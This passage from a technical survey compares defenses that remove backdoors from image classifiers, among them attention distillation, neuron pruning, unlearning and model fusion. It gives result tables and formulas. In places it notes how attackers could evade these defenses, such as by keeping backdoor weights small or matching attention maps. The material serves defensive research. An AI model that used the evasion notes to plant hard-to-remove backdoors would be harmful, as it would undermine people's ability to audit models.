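Li and colleagues tested the method on WRN-16-1, a small convolutional network with 16 layers. They ran five attacks on CIFAR-10 and a sixth on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Four of the attacks were BadNets, Blended, SIG and the label-consistent attack. The other two were Trojan, which derives a small square trigger from a trained network, and Refool, which adds what looks like a reflection in glass. The attacks poisoned between 5% and 10% of the training data, and each defense had 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

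Besides fine-tuning and fine-pruning, the comparison included mode connectivity repair, which trains a path of weight settings between two networks and uses a network partway along it. All figures are percentages, and every row except the last reports attack success rates (ASRs).

| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Mode connectivity repair | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 17.18 | 99.73 | 4.65 | 4.77 |
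| Trojan | 100 | 71.76 | 41.00 | 41.25 | 19.63 |
| Blended | 99.97 | 36.60 | 93.62 | 64.33 | 4.04 |
| Label-consistent | 99.21 | 75.08 | 29.88 | 32.95 | 9.18 |
| SIG | 99.91 | 9.18 | 74.26 | 1.62 | 2.52 |
| Refool | 95.16 | 14.38 | 63.49 | 8.76 | 3.18 |
| **Average ASR** | 99.04 | 37.36 | 67.00 | 25.59 | 7.22 |
| **Average clean accuracy** | 83.50 | 80.61 | 80.50 | 79.81 | 80.83 |

NAD had the lowest average ASR and the smallest loss of clean accuracy, 2.67 points. At the accuracy that remained, ordinary mistakes alone would give an ASR of about 2%. Four of NAD's six results are within three points of that, but the label-consistent result is clearly higher and the Trojan result is far higher.

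Fine-pruning did worst, although Li and colleagues pruned until clean accuracy matched NAD's. They attribute this to WRN-16-1 having few neurons in its last convolutional layer, which makes it likely that the same neurons are used for both the ordinary task and the backdoor, as they are under a pruning-aware attack. This reasonably explains why pruning achieved little, and it is evidence against the idea that backdoors occupy spare neurons, at least in a small network. But it doesn't explain why fine-pruning left a higher ASR than fine-tuning alone on four of the six attacks, since fine-pruning also ends with fine-tuning.

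Fine-tuning was also very sensitive to how Li and colleagues altered the clean training images. Fine-tuning with their standard recipe, which shifted and flipped the images and masked out small patches, left attack success rates of 9.18% for SIG and 14.38% for Refool. In a separate test of masking alone, the rates were 99.95% and 91.86%. Li and colleagues think such alterations help when they happen to resemble the trigger. For example, the black border that appears when an image is shifted looks a little like the BadNets patch.

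NAD's reported results look better than a defender could count on because Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, which a defender who can't see the ASR could not do. For practical use, they recommend raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level, because they found that a larger β always weakened the backdoor. This rule needs only clean images, but the table reports results for the attack-specific values. At a β of 50,000, the network lost more than half its clean accuracy. BackdoorBench's *defense.nad* documentation lists a separate β for each of three layers, as well as the power *p*, so users of that version have four values to choose.

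### Smaller clean sets and an attack designed for NAD

With 1% of the training data instead of 5%, NAD left an average ASR of 35.93% and reduced clean accuracy by 4.69 points. With 20%, it removed nearly all of the six backdoors. Fine-tuning also improved with more data but remained about ten points worse than NAD. Fine-pruning hardly improved with more than 5%. Li and colleagues attribute this to too many backdoor neurons having already been pruned, but the attack still succeeded two-thirds of the time, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

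They also tried an attack designed to be difficult for NAD. They moved the BadNets patch to the middle of the picture, where most CIFAR-10 objects are, so that the trigger would shift the network's attention less, and they varied the patch's contrast. After NAD, the attack success rate was between 3.98% and 5.83%. After fine-tuning, it was 7.51% to 12.65% for the fainter patches but 90.77% for the patch at full contrast.

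This is a mild adaptive attack. NAD compares attention maps only on clean images, so the trigger's position does not enter the loss directly. A stronger attacker could train the network so that its attention on clean images already resembles that of a fine-tuned copy, so the penalty would have little to correct. Li and colleagues leave more advanced attacks to future work.

Later tests of NAD had mixed results. In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues report that on BackdoorBench, NAD removed BadNets in all 11 runs, but fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD together succeeded in only 1 of 69 runs on four other attacks. Abad and colleagues found that NAD did best overall on CIFAR-100 but severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet.

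### Comparing attention between layers

NAD compares each layer of the student only with the same layer of the teacher. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, also compare how the maps at different depths relate to one another. They treat each attention map as a node in a graph and the distance between two maps in the same network as an edge. For maps *i* and *j*, resized to the same dimensions, the edge is

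*E*ᵢⱼ = ‖ A(*F*ᵢ) − A(*F*ⱼ) ‖₂

where *i* and *j* now number the layers. With three maps, there are three such distances.

The method, attention relation graph distillation (ARGD), adds three penalties to the cross-entropy. The node penalty compares corresponding maps, as NAD does. The edge penalty is the average squared difference between the teacher's *E*ᵢⱼ and the student's. The embedding penalty compares each of the student's maps with all of the teacher's and gives more weight to pairs that a learned measure of similarity considers related. Xia and colleagues added these penalties one at a time and averaged the results over six attacks, with 5% clean data:

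| Training | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 87.53% | 81.66% |
| Fine-tuning only | 6.29% | 79.31% |
| With the node penalty (NAD) | 5.70% | 79.04% |
| With node and edge penalties | 3.03% | 79.88% |
| With all three (ARGD) | 2.41% | 80.38% |

ARGD had the best averages, but the difference between NAD and fine-tuning was only 0.59 points. Li and colleagues had found that NAD beat fine-tuning by 30 points on the same six attacks and the same kind of network. Xia and colleagues gave fine-tuning ten additional passes over the clean data, which may have helped it. Some of their backdoors were also weak to begin with. The label-consistent attack, for example, started at only 45.94%.

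Fine-tuning had already removed most of these backdoors, which left little room for improvement. ARGD's advantage is clearer when clean data are scarce. With 1% of the training data, ARGD left an ASR of 3.58% and a clean accuracy of 76.57%, compared with 6.38% and 64.06% for NAD and 7.78% and 76.04% for fine-tuning. NAD's attention penalty therefore lowered ASR by 1.4 points relative to fine-tuning, but it also lowered accuracy by 12 points.

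### Copying what clean images need into a new network

*MEDIC* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) discards the attacker's weights and trains a new network of the same design from scratch on the clean set. For each clean image, the new network learns to reproduce the activations in the backdoored network that mattered for classifying that image. These activations provide far more information than the labels alone.

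The cloning loss, averaged over clean images *x*, is

*L*_clone = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*x*) · ((*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *g*ᵢ(*x*)) / σᵢ)²

Here *f*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* in the backdoored network, *g*ᵢ is the activation of the corresponding neuron in the clone, and σᵢ is the usual spread of the neuron's activation, which puts all neurons on the same scale. (MEDIC counts each position in a channel's grid as a separate neuron.) The weight *w*ᵢ(*x*) is the square root of the product of two scores between 0 and 1. The first is high if the image moves the neuron far from its average activation, and the second is high if a change in the neuron would strongly affect the classification loss. For example, scores of 0.16 and 0.25 give a weight of 0.2, and the weight is zero if either score is zero. The full training loss adds an ordinary classification loss to this cloning term.

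MEDIC directly uses how important each neuron is for clean data. Pruning makes one decision about each neuron for all inputs, but MEDIC calculates a new weight for each neuron on every image, so it can copy the neuron's response to ordinary images even if that neuron also helps carry the backdoor.

Xu, Tao and colleagues tested nine attacks and reported an average ASR of 8.5% after the repair, with clean accuracy about 2 points lower. When they treated all neurons as equally important, the average ASR was 36%. They used 5% of the data on CIFAR-10, and repairing a network usually took 15 minutes. The table gives the ASR for seven of the attacks, in percent, averaged over five runs. The Polygon attack places a colored shape on street scenes with traffic signs, and the Filter attack applies a photo filter to such scenes.

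| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | MEDIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| WaNet | 96.5 | 13.2 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| SIG | 94.5 | 68.3 | 41.9 | 55.8 | 1.5 |
| Label-consistent | 100.0 | 89.2 | 99.6 | 95.9 | 16.8 |
| Polygon | 99.9 | 60.4 | 47.9 | 19.4 | 13.2 |
| Filter | 100.0 | 62.0 | 56.6 | 47.9 | 17.8 |
| Trigger optimized against cloning | 98.5 | 94.9 | 77.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |

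All the methods removed BadNets, and starting from scratch had no advantage there. MEDIC was much better on the backdoors that survived fine-tuning, although it left around 17% on two of them, which is too much to attribute to ordinary mistakes. The last row is an adaptive attack whose trigger strongly activates the neurons to which MEDIC assigns high importance. Xu, Tao and colleagues say the attack fails because the clean images don't contain the trigger. The clone learns to connect those neurons to the output only as clean images require.

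NAD's most striking result is on the label-consistent attack, which still succeeded 95.9% of the time here, compared with 9.18% in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Xu, Tao and colleagues say that NAD depends on how well the initial fine-tuning works, and fine-tuning did fail on this attack. That can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning alone left a 75.08% success rate in Li and colleagues' experiments, yet NAD still achieved 9.18%. In a separate comparison on the label-consistent attack, Xu, Tao and colleagues found that the older methods removed the backdoor much less effectively if the attacker had randomly shifted, flipped or otherwise altered images while training the network. Such changes are routine in training image classifiers, so an attacker could benefit from them without knowing anything about the defense.

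## Adversarial neuron pruning: deleting neurons that are sensitive to small changes

Wu and Wang proposed adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) in 2021. It deletes about one neuron in twenty and leaves the weights of the others unchanged, whereas neural attention distillation keeps every neuron and retrains the weights. ANP resembles the first half of fine-pruning, but it deletes neurons that cause errors when altered slightly, whether or not clean images activate them. With 500 clean images, it reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Later tests on a wider range of networks found much higher ASRs after ANP.

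### Causing the backdoor's errors without the trigger

ANP relies on Wu and Wang's finding that small changes to a backdoored network's weights and biases can make it assign clean images to the target class. They observed this by comparing a clean ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, with two backdoored ones. One was backdoored with BadNets and the other with the input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image.

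The sensitivity seems to come from the backdoor rather than from unbalanced training data. Imbalance was a possible cause because BadNets relabels images, which left the target class with 7,250 training images and every other class with 4,750, and a disturbed network might fall back on its most common class. But a clean network trained on equally unbalanced data was about as robust as the ordinary clean network. A network with the SIG backdoor, which leaves the classes balanced, also misclassified images as the target class when disturbed.

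### The objective and the training loop

ANP gives each neuron a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its incoming weights. It chooses the masks by solving

min over *m* of [ α · *L*(*m* ⊙ *w*, *b*) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of *L*((*m* + δ) ⊙ *w*, (1 + ξ) ⊙ *b*) ]

- *L* is the average cross-entropy on the clean set, for the weights and biases in the parentheses.
- *w* and *b* are the network's weights and biases, which stay fixed.
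- *m* contains one mask per neuron.
- δ and ξ contain one relative change per neuron, to its weights and its bias. Each lies between −ε and ε.
- ε is the perturbation budget, normally 0.4.
- α sets how much the ordinary clean loss counts, normally 0.2.
- ⊙ multiplies all the weights of a neuron, or its bias, by that neuron's number.

The first term protects neurons that clean images need. The second is the loss after the most damaging changes within the budget, and the masks can lower it by weakening neurons that make such damage possible. The procedure is as follows:

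1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images and draw random values of δ and ξ within the budget.
3. Move each of these values by ε in the direction that increases the loss, then cut it back to the budget if it has gone too far.
4. Hold δ and ξ fixed and adjust the masks slightly to lower the whole objective, keeping them between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, normally 2,000 times.
6. Set masks below a threshold, normally 0.2, to 0 and all the others to 1.

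Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's weighted sum and would cancel a change to its weights. In these networks, ANP perturbs and masks the scale and shift parameters that follow the rescaling.

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, and ANP learns one mask per neuron. Wu and Wang attribute ANP's success with little data to this small number of masks.

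### An example with three neurons

Suppose a network has three neurons. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the target class, so a clean image is classified correctly when the margin is positive.

| Neuron | Weighted input | Bias | Activation | Effect on margin per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, recognizes an ordinary feature | 4 | 0 | 4 | +1 |
| B, responds to the trigger | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
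| C, idle | 1 | −4 | 0 | −3 |

The margin is 4. If the trigger raises B's weighted input to 6, B's activation becomes 4 and the margin falls to 4 − 12 = −8, so the network predicts the target class.

Now remove the trigger and allow changes of up to 40%. The worst changes lower A's activation to 2.4 and raise B's to 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6. C stays inactive because 1.4 − 2.4 is negative. The margin is 2.4 − 4.8 = −2.4, and the network chooses the target class for a clean image. Deleting each neuron in turn gives these margins:

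| Neuron deleted | Margin without changes | Margin after the worst changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −2.4 |
| A | 0 | −4.8 |
| B | 4 | 2.4 |
| C | 4 | −2.4 |

Deleting B is the only deletion that makes the network robust, and it doesn't hurt performance on clean images. Mean activation can't distinguish B from C because it is zero for both. Perturbation could still have strengthened B if it had been slightly active on clean images, so ANP doesn't require a backdoor neuron to be dormant. However, Wu and Wang's explanation of why the method works assumes that backdoor neurons are nearly inactive on clean data.

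The threshold used in the last step also affects whether the backdoor is removed. As B's mask *m* falls, its worst-case activation is 2*m* − 0.4, which reaches zero at *m* = 0.2. Lowering the mask further does not reduce the loss. A threshold of 0.3 would delete B, but a threshold of 0.1 would reset its mask to 1 and restore the entire backdoor.

ANP may leave a neuron in place if it serves both the backdoor and the ordinary task, because removing it would increase the first term of the objective. An attacker who controls training can create such neurons deliberately, as in the pruning-aware attack on fine-pruning.

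### Results with 5,000, 500 and 50 clean images

The table shows Wu and Wang's results on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images, as percentages averaged over five runs. Every row except the last gives ASR. In the all-to-all version of the input-aware attack, the trigger makes the network assign each image to the next class in the list instead of to a single target class.

| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning, high learning rate | Fine-pruning | ANP |
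|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97 | 2.95 | 5.34 | 0.45 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 10.20 | 65.39 | 0.46 |
| Input-aware, one target | 98.49 | 1.70 | 20.73 | 0.88 |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 92.88 | 1.83 | 32.36 | 0.86 |
| Label-consistent | 99.94 | 1.17 | 3.40 | 3.98 |
| SIG | 94.26 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| **Average ASR** | 97.59 | 3.04 | 21.26 | 1.15 |
| **Average clean accuracy** | 93.99 | 86.95 | 92.00 | 92.52 |

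Fine-tuning was nearly as good at removing the backdoors, but it cost seven points of accuracy. ANP's largest loss was 3.5 points, on BadNets.

With 5,000 clean images, ANP left an average ASR of 1.9% and a clean accuracy of 93.5%. With only 50, the ASR was 2.1% and the accuracy 87.5%, so using a very small clean set mainly reduced accuracy. Results for the Blended attack varied more between runs with 50 images, with an average ASR of 5.7% and a standard deviation of almost nine points.

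Against the Blended attack, ANP deleted 233 neurons, or 4.8% of the network. The location of the deleted neurons can matter more than their number. In a small digit classifier backdoored with BadNets, deleting two neurons from the second convolutional layer reduced ASR to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.04%. Deleting 150 neurons from a later, fully connected layer left ASR at 4.42% and accuracy at 92.48%.

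Deleting more neurons didn't always help. When Wu and Wang used ten search steps instead of one to find the worst changes, ANP deleted 296 neurons, but Blended's ASR was 31.34%, compared with 0.46% for one step. They think a thorough search with a large budget makes too many neurons look suspicious. But with a budget of 0.1, using ten steps instead of one reduced ASR from 65.19% to 0.90%.

They also learned masks without any perturbation, using only the clean loss. Deleting neurons in the order given by these masks still removed the BadNets backdoor after about 5% of neurons were deleted, but clean accuracy also began to fall sharply. The backdoor neurons were therefore among those that contributed less to clean accuracy, but they were mixed with neurons that the network needed. This partly supports the idea that backdoors occupy unimportant parts of a network, but suggests that importance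 to clean accuracy alone is a poor way to find them.

ANP doesn't train the network after pruning, so these results leave open whether ASR would rise again if someone did.

### Channel Lipschitz pruning: measuring sensitivity without data

In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) estimate sensitivity from the weights alone. Because a trigger changes the input only a little but the output a lot, they expect some channels to amplify it strongly.

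The Lipschitz constant of a function *g* is the smallest number *K* for which

‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *K* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖

for every pair of inputs. It limits how much a change in the input can change the output. For channel *k* in layer *l*, an upper limit is

*K*ₖ ≤ σ(*W*ₖ) · σ(*W*⁽¹⁾) · … · σ(*W*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

where σ is the most that a weight matrix can stretch a vector, *W*ₖ contains the channel's own weights, and the other matrices belong to the earlier layers. The factors for the earlier layers are the same for every channel in a layer, so comparing channels requires only σ(*W*ₖ). Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) deletes a channel if

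σ(*W*ₖ) > μ + *u* · *s*

Here μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of σ(*W*ₖ) within the layer, and *u* is a number the defender chooses. With a mean of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and *u* = 3, CLP deletes every channel with σ(*W*ₖ) above 1.6.

To test the idea, Zheng and colleagues measured how much the BadNets trigger changed each channel's output in a ResNet-18. The channels with the largest changes generally had unusually high limits. A defender without the trigger couldn't make this comparison but could still calculate the limits.

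On CIFAR-10, with *u* = 3, CLP reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. On Tiny-ImageNet, with *u* = 5, ASR fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and accuracy from 63.43% to 62.39%. Repairing a CIFAR-10 network took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor.

The paper reports a much higher average ASR for ANP on CIFAR-10, 18.23%, but this comparison may be unreliable. For three of the seven attacks, its ASR and accuracy figures for ANP match those for neural attention distillation to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

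The channels CLP deletes have unusually large weights, so a defender who deleted small weights first would reach them last. Yet deleting them lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than a percentage point, so channels with large weights can still contribute little to the ordinary task.

### Magnitude-based neuron pruning: large weights with little clean use

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) examined this relationship in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* by deleting each filter separately and measuring how much the loss rose on clean images and on triggered images labelled with the attacker's class. Some filters mattered mainly for clean classification or mainly for the backdoor, some for both, and some for neither. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters whose removal raised the clean loss by the same amount.

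They explain this with weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks weights unless they help reduce the loss. In a clean network, the size of a filter's weights should therefore roughly reflect how useful the filter is for the ordinary task. If a filter also serves the backdoor, its weights stay larger than its usefulness on clean images would explain.

Magnitude-based neuron pruning (MNP) looks for this excess:

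1. Train a copy of the network to do badly on clean images, with a penalty on large weights. This mainly shrinks weights that the ordinary task uses.
2. On this copy, learn a mask between 0 and 1 for each filter, with the aim of restoring clean performance while keeping the masks on large filters low.
3. On the original network, learn a second set of masks, between 1 and 2, which identifies filters that clean accuracy depends on.
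4. Add the two masks for each filter and delete the filters with the lowest totals. The experiments deleted 30 per network.

The second step minimizes

*L* + λ · Σₖ ‖*w*ₖ‖ · *m*ₖ

where ‖*w*ₖ‖ is the size of filter *k* in the copy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two filters are equally useful on clean images but one is four times as large, keeping the larger one costs four times as much, so its mask falls first.

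The paper tested defenses against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using 500 clean images for ANP and MNP and none for CLP. The first row below averages seven attacks, including BadNets, Blended, SIG and WaNet. The other three are feature collision, DFST and LIRA, which the paper describes as more advanced attacks that manipulate a network's internal features or adapt to defenses. All figures are ASRs in percent.

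| Attack | No repair | ANP | CLP | MNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven attacks | 99.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Feature collision | 100.0 | 77.4 | 65.9 | 1.9 |
| DFST | 100.0 | 19.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| LIRA | 97.8 | 21.3 | 60.6 | 9.7 |

All three methods worked well on seven of the ten attacks, but ANP and CLP did much worse on the other three. Across all ten, MNP reduced average accuracy from about 92.9% to 92.2%. Li, Jiang and Yi say that DFST and LIRA can produce backdoor filters with smaller weights, which makes these filters hard to distinguish from ones that do nothing. Large weights are therefore a common side effect of planting a backdoor, but an attacker may be able to avoid them.

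Deleting the filters that serve both tasks damages ordinary performance, which also contradicts the strict version of the low-importance claim. MNP was less effective when the attacker had poisoned few images. With BadNets in only 250 training images, it left an ASR of 10.4% and reduced clean accuracy from 92.4% to 85.8%. The paper suggests that backdoor neurons are harder to distinguish from other neurons at low poisoning rates.

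### Choosing a threshold on an unfamiliar network

Each method ranks neurons, but the defender still has to decide how many to delete. Wu and Wang found that thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 gave low ASR and high accuracy in four convolutional designs. That range is fairly wide, but all four networks had the BadNets backdoor, and MobileNet-V2 needed a perturbation budget below 0.4 because mask training failed at that value. Deleting a fixed share of neurons would transfer less well between networks, since ResNet-18 needed to lose at least 5% of its neurons and MobileNet-V2 lost a lot of accuracy when more than 5% were deleted.

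A defender who can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) may lose more accuracy for the same repair. When Xu and colleagues chose ANP's threshold without using ASR, the accuracy loss on control networks that had never been poisoned rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

The settings also vary widely between models. For vision-language models, which process both images and text, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* used an ANP budget of 0.012 and a threshold of 0.5, and set CLP's *u* to 1. Zheng and colleagues recommend a *u* of 3 to 4 in general, but the best value for their VGG-16 network was about 9, which didn't work on other designs. CLP needs no data to calculate its ranking, but without data a defender can't check how a chosen *u* affects accuracy.

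*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest recent test of ANP, combining eight attacks, four convolutional designs, three datasets and three poisoning rates. The paper's own method learns a mask together with its inverse. The mask should remove the backdoor, and the inverse should keep it but remove parts that the ordinary task needs. Both leave most neurons in place. The table gives the median ASR, with the median relative loss of clean accuracy in brackets, both in percent.

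| Clean images per class | Fine-pruning | ANP | Invertible masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.5 (3.2) | 51.4 (0.0) | 5.6 (17.3) |
| 10 | 6.0 (6.2) | 25.2 (0.0) | 4.7 (9.8) |
| 100 | 12.4 (0.4) | 16.7 (0.0) | 4.2 (6.5) |

ANP did worse than the older fine-pruning at every size. Its median accuracy loss of zero suggests that it often deleted too little, possibly because its threshold was set too cautiously for many of the networks. But the results varied considerably between attacks and designs, so a better threshold might not have been enough. The new method removed more of the backdoors but reduced accuracy substantially when clean images were scarce.

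Pruning a transformer also requires choosing which parts to prune. *PASTA* (2026) applied ANP to the fully connected layers of a small image transformer, and deleting 10% of their neurons reduced clean accuracy to 27.6%. Dunnett and colleagues instead used their method to mask embedding dimensions, which are the positions in the list of numbers that represents each piece of an image. In a larger transformer trained on traffic signs, this left median ASRs of 2.2% to 6.9% for BadNets and relative accuracy losses of at most 4%. For the input-aware attack, the median ASR was at least 67%, even with 100 clean images per class.

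## Unlearning: finding backdoor neurons and erasing reconstructed triggers

Unlearning trains a network to forget something it has learned, and researchers use it to remove backdoors in two ways. Some make a copy of the network forget the ordinary task, see which neurons change most, and then delete or reset those neurons in the original. Others search for a pattern that works like the trigger and train the network to ignore it. The first method doesn't require reconstructing the trigger, but deleting or resetting neurons damages the network if the ordinary task also uses them. The second keeps every neuron but depends on finding a pattern close enough to the attacker's trigger.

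### Forgetting clean images to locate the backdoor

Li and colleagues introduced reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) in 2023. It trains a copy of the network to misclassify clean images, then learns a mask for each neuron to restore the copy's performance on clean images. The masks determine which neurons to delete. Magnitude-based neuron pruning follows similar steps and adds a penalty on large weights.

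*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* proposes two-stage backdoor defense (TSBD), which ranks neurons by neuron weight change (NWC) instead of using masks. NWC is the sum of the absolute changes in a neuron's weights during clean unlearning.

Unlearning clean images changes largely the same neurons as unlearning triggered ones. The paper's explanation is that many neurons in a backdoored network respond more strongly to triggered images than to clean ones, and that training can change these strong responses most easily. Unlearning triggered images weakens them. Unlearning clean images strengthens them further, so they overwhelm the responses that ordinary classification needs. The same neurons rank high in both cases because NWC measures the size of a change, not its direction.

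The researchers also checked the ranking using the actual trigger, which a defender wouldn't have. They measured how much adding the trigger changed each neuron's activation, then compared the most affected neurons with those each method selected. Whatever share of neurons was selected, NWC matched the most affected neurons better than fine-pruning, channel Lipschitz pruning, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) and RNP did.

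### Resetting weights and fine-tuning with a gradient penalty

TSBD has four steps:

1. Train a copy of the network to raise its loss on the clean set, until it does about as badly as guessing.
2. Calculate the NWC of every neuron and select the highest 15%.
3. Pool the weights of the selected neurons, find the 70% that changed most, and set these to zero in the original network.
4. Fine-tune the original network on the clean set, with a penalty on large gradients.

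Suppose a network has three neurons with three weights each, and the defender selects two neurons and resets half of their weights:

| Neuron | Original weights | Weights after unlearning | Changes | NWC | Weights after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −0.2, 0.8 | 0.9, −0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.6 | 1.1 | 0, −0.2, 0 |
| B | 0.3, 0.6, −0.4 | 0.6, 0.55, −0.2 | 0.3, 0.05, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0, 0.6, −0.4 |
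| C | 0.7, −0.5, 0.1 | 0.8, −0.4, 0.15 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.7, −0.5, 0.1 |

A and B have the highest NWC. They have six weights between them. Of the three that changed most, two are in A and one is in B, so A loses more of its weights than B.

The loss for the final step is

*L*_ft = *L* + λ · ‖∇*L*‖₂

where *L* is the cross-entropy on the clean set and ∇*L* is its gradient with respect to the weights θ. The paper adds the penalty because neurons in backdoored networks had larger gradients than neurons in clean ones. Computing the gradient of a gradient is expensive, so TSBD approximates it by

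∇*L*_ft ≈ (1 − α) · ∇*L*(θ) + α · ∇*L*(θ + *r* · ∇*L*(θ)/‖∇*L*(θ)‖₂)

with α = λ/*r*. At the standard settings of *r* = 0.05 and α = 0.7, 70% of each update comes from the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is slightly higher.

### What TSBD achieved and what resetting costs

The paper tested TSBD on PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, with 10% poisoning and 5% clean data. The attacks included LF, which uses a smooth, low-frequency trigger, and SSBA, which generates a different faint trigger for each image. The table gives average percentages over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on Tiny-ImageNet. I-BAU is a method that erases a reconstructed trigger.

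| Repair | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet ASR | Tiny-ImageNet clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.29 | 91.34 | 99.19 | 56.22 |
| Fine-tuning | 34.75 | 92.13 | 40.94 | 55.63 |
| ANP | 36.53 | 91.02 | 40.21 | 52.92 |
| RNP | 29.28 | 88.99 | 0.02 | 32.24 |
| I-BAU | 17.44 | 87.86 | 86.17 | 52.05 |
| TSBD | 2.18 | 91.70 | 1.01 | 53.83 |

RNP removed the backdoors on Tiny-ImageNet almost completely, but it reduced the networks' accuracy by 24 points. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy after TSBD was slightly higher than before the repair. Accuracy rose only for the networks attacked with SIG, WaNet and the input-aware attack, and fine-tuning alone improved those three by similar amounts. On the other five networks, TSBD reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 2 points. The gain therefore probably comes from extra training on clean images. Xu and colleagues later examined it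 with networks that were never poisoned.

Resetting neurons lowers clean accuracy. In separate tests on BadNets, Blended, LF and SSBA, the researchers kept resetting neurons until ASR was at most 0.05%. Clean accuracy fell to between 69.5% and 76.4% when they set every weight of the selected neurons to zero, and to between 80.9% and 83.1% when they reset only the weights that changed most. The selected neurons therefore also contributed to the ordinary task, and some of their weights mattered more to the backdoor than others. This contradicts the idea that backdoors sit in neurons of low importance, though a similar idea may still hold for individual weights.

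Fine-tuning restored the accuracy and also brought back some of the backdoor:

| Attack | After the reset: ASR (accuracy) | Ordinary fine-tuning: ASR (accuracy) | Fine-tuning with the penalty: ASR (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0% (80.94%) | 1.69% (90.66%) | 1.37% (90.72%) |
| Blended | 0% (82.72%) | 6.39% (91.40%) | 2.61% (91.61%) |
| LF | 0% (82.42%) | 5.57% (91.51%) | 2.64% (91.20%) |
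| SSBA | 0% (83.10%) | 7.60% (91.12%) | 1.66% (91.57%) |

The penalty reduced the rebound by three to six points on every attack except BadNets, where the rebound was already small. ASR rose from zero even though the fine-tuning used only clean images, so a zero ASR immediately after a reset may not last. Other researchers have tested directly whether removed backdoors return.

On BadNets and Blended, the paper varied the share of selected neurons from 1% to 90% and the share of reset weights from 40% to 80%. ASR stayed low and accuracy stayed high over a wide range of these settings. This tolerance helps a defender who can't measure ASR. But if selecting far more neurons than necessary makes little difference, some of TSBD's success may come from heavily disrupting and retraining the network rather than from locating the backdoor precisely. The method also did worse at 1% poisoning. The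 paper suggests this is because a weaker backdoor leaves less obvious weight changes.

### Probing with random noise and refilling the pruned neurons

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, showed that the probe doesn't need clean images. They generated images of random noise, gave them random labels and trained a copy of the network for 20 steps to raise its loss on them. The neuron weight change (NWC) from this random unlearning also correlated with the NWC from unlearning triggered images. They deleted the neurons with the highest NWC from the original network.

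Without clean data, a defender can't fine-tune the pruned network to restore its accuracy. Lin and colleagues instead fill the gaps with weights from the surviving neurons and average the result with the backdoored network. They decide which weights go where by optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from a set of sources to a set of destinations at the lowest total cost. For each layer, they find

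min over *T* of Σᵢⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ · *C*ᵢⱼ

*T*ᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from surviving neuron *i* to position *j* in the original layer, and *C*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the two neurons' weights. All the survivors supply equal amounts. Each position receives an amount proportional to its NWC, so the most suspicious positions receive the most. The new weights at position *j* are the average of what arrives there. The repaired network is

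θ* = λ · θ_transported + (1 − λ) · θ_backdoored

Suppose a layer has neurons A, B and C with NWCs of 1, 1 and 2, and the defender has deleted C. A and B each supply half of the total. Positions A and B each receive a quarter, and position C receives half. The optimal plan fills positions A and B with their own weights and sends the remaining quarter from each to position C, which therefore receives the average of A's and B's weights. With λ = 0.5, A and B stay the same, while the new C is half the old C and half that average. Fusion weakens the suspected backdoor neuron and gives it some ordinary function instead of deleting it.

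Lin and colleagues tested each stage separately on CIFAR-10. The table gives ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Attack | No repair | Pruning only | Averaging without transport | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03% (91.32%) | 1.56% (84.98%) | 81.13% (91.30%) | 1.08% (90.11%) |
| Blended | 99.92% (93.47%) | 4.71% (69.08%) | 16.76% (92.06%) | 1.64% (92.01%) |
| LF | 99.28% (93.19%) | 0.83% (54.15%) | 60.40% (90.97%) | 9.69% (87.68%) |
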